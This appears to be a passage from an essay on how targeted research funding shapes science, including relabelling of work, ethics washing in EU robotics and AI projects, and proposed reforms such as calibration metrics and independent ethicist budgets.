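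*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), compares the publications of Norwegian and Swiss researchers before, during and after a grant. Researchers with targeted grants did not clearly change topic more, or more abruptly, than those who had proposed their own. This finding is compatible with the Swedish study's, despite their apparent opposition, because RoRI measured how far researchers moved, while the Swedish study measured whether they moved towards the call. Researchers with targeted grants could change topic no more than their colleagues and still move closer to the funder's aims.

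Redirecting researchers may also affect the quality of their work. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, analysed nearly a million biomedical publications. Teams with more past work on a topic were more likely to write one of the 5% most cited papers, and this experience mattered more than whether they had concentrated on the topic. But Alnor notes that experienced researchers may also gain citations because their colleagues know them, so the finding doesn't establish that funders should favour people already in the field. A team that has run acceptance surveys for twenty years would probably produce another well-cited one, but the citations might partly reflect the team's reputation.

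### Old work under a new label

Researchers can also change how they describe their work without changing the work itself. In *Governing Science*, a review of research on how policy affects science, Gläser and Laudel (2016) have little doubt that targeted funding produces both "window dressing" and more research on the intended topic. They found far less evidence on how the content of the research changes.

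One of the few studies they cite compared how Canadian and Dutch scientists responded to national priority programmes in the 1990s. The Canadians seem to have used the programmes as another source of money for work they were already doing, while the Dutch expanded the fields their government had chosen. According to the study, this was because Dutch researchers had enough basic funding to continue their existing work and add the new topics, whereas the Canadians needed the priority money to keep their laboratories running. A funder that wants honest proposals for its priority programmes may therefore have to ensure that researchers can keep working without priority money.

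Other funders can also offset a government's restriction. In 2001 the US government limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, and such research declined until 2003. It then recovered, mainly because elite universities had other money and American scientists worked with colleagues abroad. Private funders could likewise pay for AI safety research on questions that governments leave out, if those questions interest them.

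Broad labels make it easier for researchers to relabel their work. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, discuss terms such as "nanotechnology" and "sustainability research", which help new fields win money but also put pressure on researchers to be relevant. "Trustworthy AI" works similarly, since the EU has funded models of turbulence under that heading. The label can protect good engineering when research on acceptance is in fashion. It can also bind researchers later. Gläser and Laudel describe a cycle in which promises made to win a grant become results that funders expect.

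Relabelling is also a problem for studies of whether funders steer research, because these studies judge topics largely from words or indexing terms. If a scientist adds "trustworthy" to an abstract and changes nothing else, a text-matching algorithm may record a shift towards the funding call's topic. RoRI found that papers crediting a targeted grant were more clearly on the grant's topic than the same researchers' other work. Some of these researchers may have done new work on the topic as a separate project, and others may have chosen words that matched the grant for the paper the funder would read.

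Changes of direction may not last either. ACSH, an American advocacy group, reports from an early version of Myers's paper that many researchers went back to their main interests when the award ended. Projects can also depart from the funder's plan before the award ends. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists and found that changes between grant and publication were common, often because of an accident, a failure or a new collaborator. One interviewee compared funders to trains, which can reach only the planned destination, and jeeps, which can explore.

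The Georgia team needed flexible funding when it turned from studying trust to studying overtrust. Under an EU grant agreement that promised an acceptance survey, the researchers would have had to negotiate that change with the Commission.

### Ethicists inside technical projects

Relabelling gives researchers some protection from a funder, but an ethicist who joins an engineering project also depends on the engineers. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a 2026 essay by Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues for the philosophy site Daily Nous, describes two cases. In one, "Sarah", a law lecturer based on a real person, declined to be ethics adviser to a digital surveillance project because she thought it conflicted with human rights. She later learned that the application had named her as its adviser and that the project had been funded. She wrote to the funding agency, which did not answer.

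"Adam", a character loosely based on other researchers' work, takes a doctoral post studying how governments can use AI responsibly. He hears that the technology company and officials on his team will act on his recommendations, but they dispute, set aside or ignore them.

In a comment below the essay, the philosopher Paula Boddington described a similar experience. Almost twenty years ago she took a post on the ethics of an EU-funded genomics project, but the research was already under way and there was almost nothing for her to do. She spent three years inventing tasks. In her view, the post existed because it improved the project's chances of winning funding. The experience did lead to a book in which she could mention ethics washing.

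These accounts show that a project can pass its funder's assessment even if its ethicist has no influence or has refused to take part. They cannot show how often this happens, because people with a grievance have more reason to write about their projects, and one of the three cases is partly invented. Adam's colleagues might also have had good reasons to reject some of his advice. It would help to know how many of an ethicist's recommendations a team adopted, and whether any of those required the team to give something up.

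Herzog and colleagues distinguish ethics washing from the steering of a field. In ethics washing, a sponsor uses researchers to draw attention away from a problem, and their conclusions make no real difference to whether anyone adopts the technology. In steering, researchers take over an outsider's questions, for example when they ask how to use driverless cars responsibly and stop asking whether we need them. Researchers may not be able to tell that either is happening. For example, a company might fund a professorship before the scandal it has in mind becomes public.

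The distinction between ethics washing and steering fits these cases quite well. Sarah's project is ethics washing, or something worse. Robotics4EU is better described as steering, because its team did real work on data protection and law within a plan whose goal was adoption.

De Pagter argues that ethicists and engineers should work closely together "midstream", a borrowed term for the stage between deciding what research to fund and regulating what comes out of it. At this stage engineers make many choices that outsiders never see, such as what a robot records or when it interrupts someone. A person in the laboratory can question those choices while they are still easy to change. But the decision to build the robot comes earlier, and an ethicist who arrives midstream usually has to accept it. De Pagter also reports the objection that collaboration can be counterproductive and that change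 sometimes needs more disruptive methods.

### A count of what projects measure

Counting projects could settle how much EU-funded research was about acceptance, which examples can't do because each side can pick its own. Researchers could search the CORDIS database for projects on robots or AI whose call mentions trust, acceptance or ethics, draw 200 at random and classify each by its main outcome measure.

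| Code | What the project measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Attitudes to a system, or how much people use it | Robotics4EU's survey on 11 robots |
| System | Performance or faults | THEMIS 5.0's accuracy for individual cases |
| Match | Whether reliance follows performance | A trial that counts the right and wrong advice nurses follow |
| Neither | Guidelines, networks, working practices | REELER's study of robot makers |

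The coders should use deliverables and published results rather than project summaries, which applicants write partly to please assessors. They might label TRUMAN "user" from its summary, but they would label it "system" from its work on resisting attacks. Two people should each code every project without seeing the funding call, and report how often they agreed. At an hour per project, this would take each person five weeks.

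With 200 projects, the margin of error on any share would be at most about seven percentage points. The team should also report the shares by budget and separate research grants from coordination grants.

Other people could then code the wording of the calls. If half the projects answering calls that stress acceptance measured users, and 30% of the others did, a study with 100 projects in each group would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Finding that difference would not prove that the wording caused it, because researchers who like surveys may choose calls that stress acceptance. A stronger test would be to follow one topic through several work programmes and check whether the measures changed after officials changed the text.

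None of the critics discussed here relies on a count of this kind. Krüger and Wilson sampled texts about trust, not research projects. The nine rows in the table above cannot replace such a count, because they are mostly prominent programmes and six are not EU projects. Even a perfect count would not show whether the research produced unwarranted trust.

### Remedies and what they cost

Funders could require calibration as an outcome, for example by asking applicants to report how often users follow a system when it is right and how often when it is wrong. An acceptance campaign that raised both rates equally would then earn no credit. Meeting this requirement is expensive, because someone has to establish the right answer in every case, and impossible for robots that exist only as designs. Funders would also have to set a minimum standard of performance, since a useless robot that everyone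 ignores would otherwise pass, and insist on seeing the figures, which the summary of DARPA's programme left out. If nobody can yet detect a fault in advanced AI, researchers need a test for it before they can measure calibration.

Funders could also pay for negative findings, to address the lack of any published advice against a product. They could keep back part of a grant until the team has published what failed, and ask it to state in advance which result would lead it to advise against the system. DAISY's registry entry doesn't specify such a result. The sums need not be large. If Robotics4EU had reserved 5% of its budget, it would have had about €13,600 for each of its 11 robots, enough to follow up with the makers on what they had changed, though not to run a trial. The main objection is that companies can refuse to take part. REELER got into laboratories only by promising confidentiality,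 and fewer firms would admit a team that had to publish the firms' failures. A bonus for bad results would also encourage researchers to report trivial faults, so the funder should pay the same whatever they find.

Ethicists could have a budget that the technical partners do not control. Bajart's plan for sister projects, with €300,000 to €500,000 each, came close to this. An ethicist paid this way could write an unwelcome report without losing their salary, and could send it straight to the funder. But engineers may tell an outsider less, and the midstream choices that de Pagter cares about are the hardest to see from outside. The ethicist would also still depend on the funder, which may already have assumed in its call that people should adopt the robot. A much cheaper reform, which would have helped Sarah, is for the agency to ask everyone named in an application to confirm that they have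 agreed to take part before it awards the grant.

Herzog and colleagues doubt that universities will act, because managers do not want to lose the income. They would rather have academics agree among themselves which projects to refuse, so that nobody can justify accepting one by saying a less scrupulous colleague would take it anyway. They admit that academics have found it difficult to police one another. Such an agreement would also be hardest on people like Adam, who need the post.

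Finally, people affected by a technology could help write the calls. The EPSRC has tried this. In a letter to Times Higher Education, the council explained that a public consultation, along with advice from researchers and users, had helped it choose the focus of a call on nanotechnology in healthcare. It was responding to the magazine's report that the public had stopped the funding of some research, and said that it had set priorities for one call and had not judged the merits of a whole field. The public had more influence in that call than in Robotics4EU, where citizens gave their views after the Commission had chosen adoption as the goal.

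Consulting affected groups takes time, and officials still decide whom to invite. Boddington warns that such consultation is often superficial and raises expectations that nobody meets. Participants also cannot be expected to choose between research methods. A care-home resident has no particular reason to know which optimiser a laboratory should study, but she can tell officials that she worries more about a robot giving her the wrong tablet than about it having an unfriendly voice.
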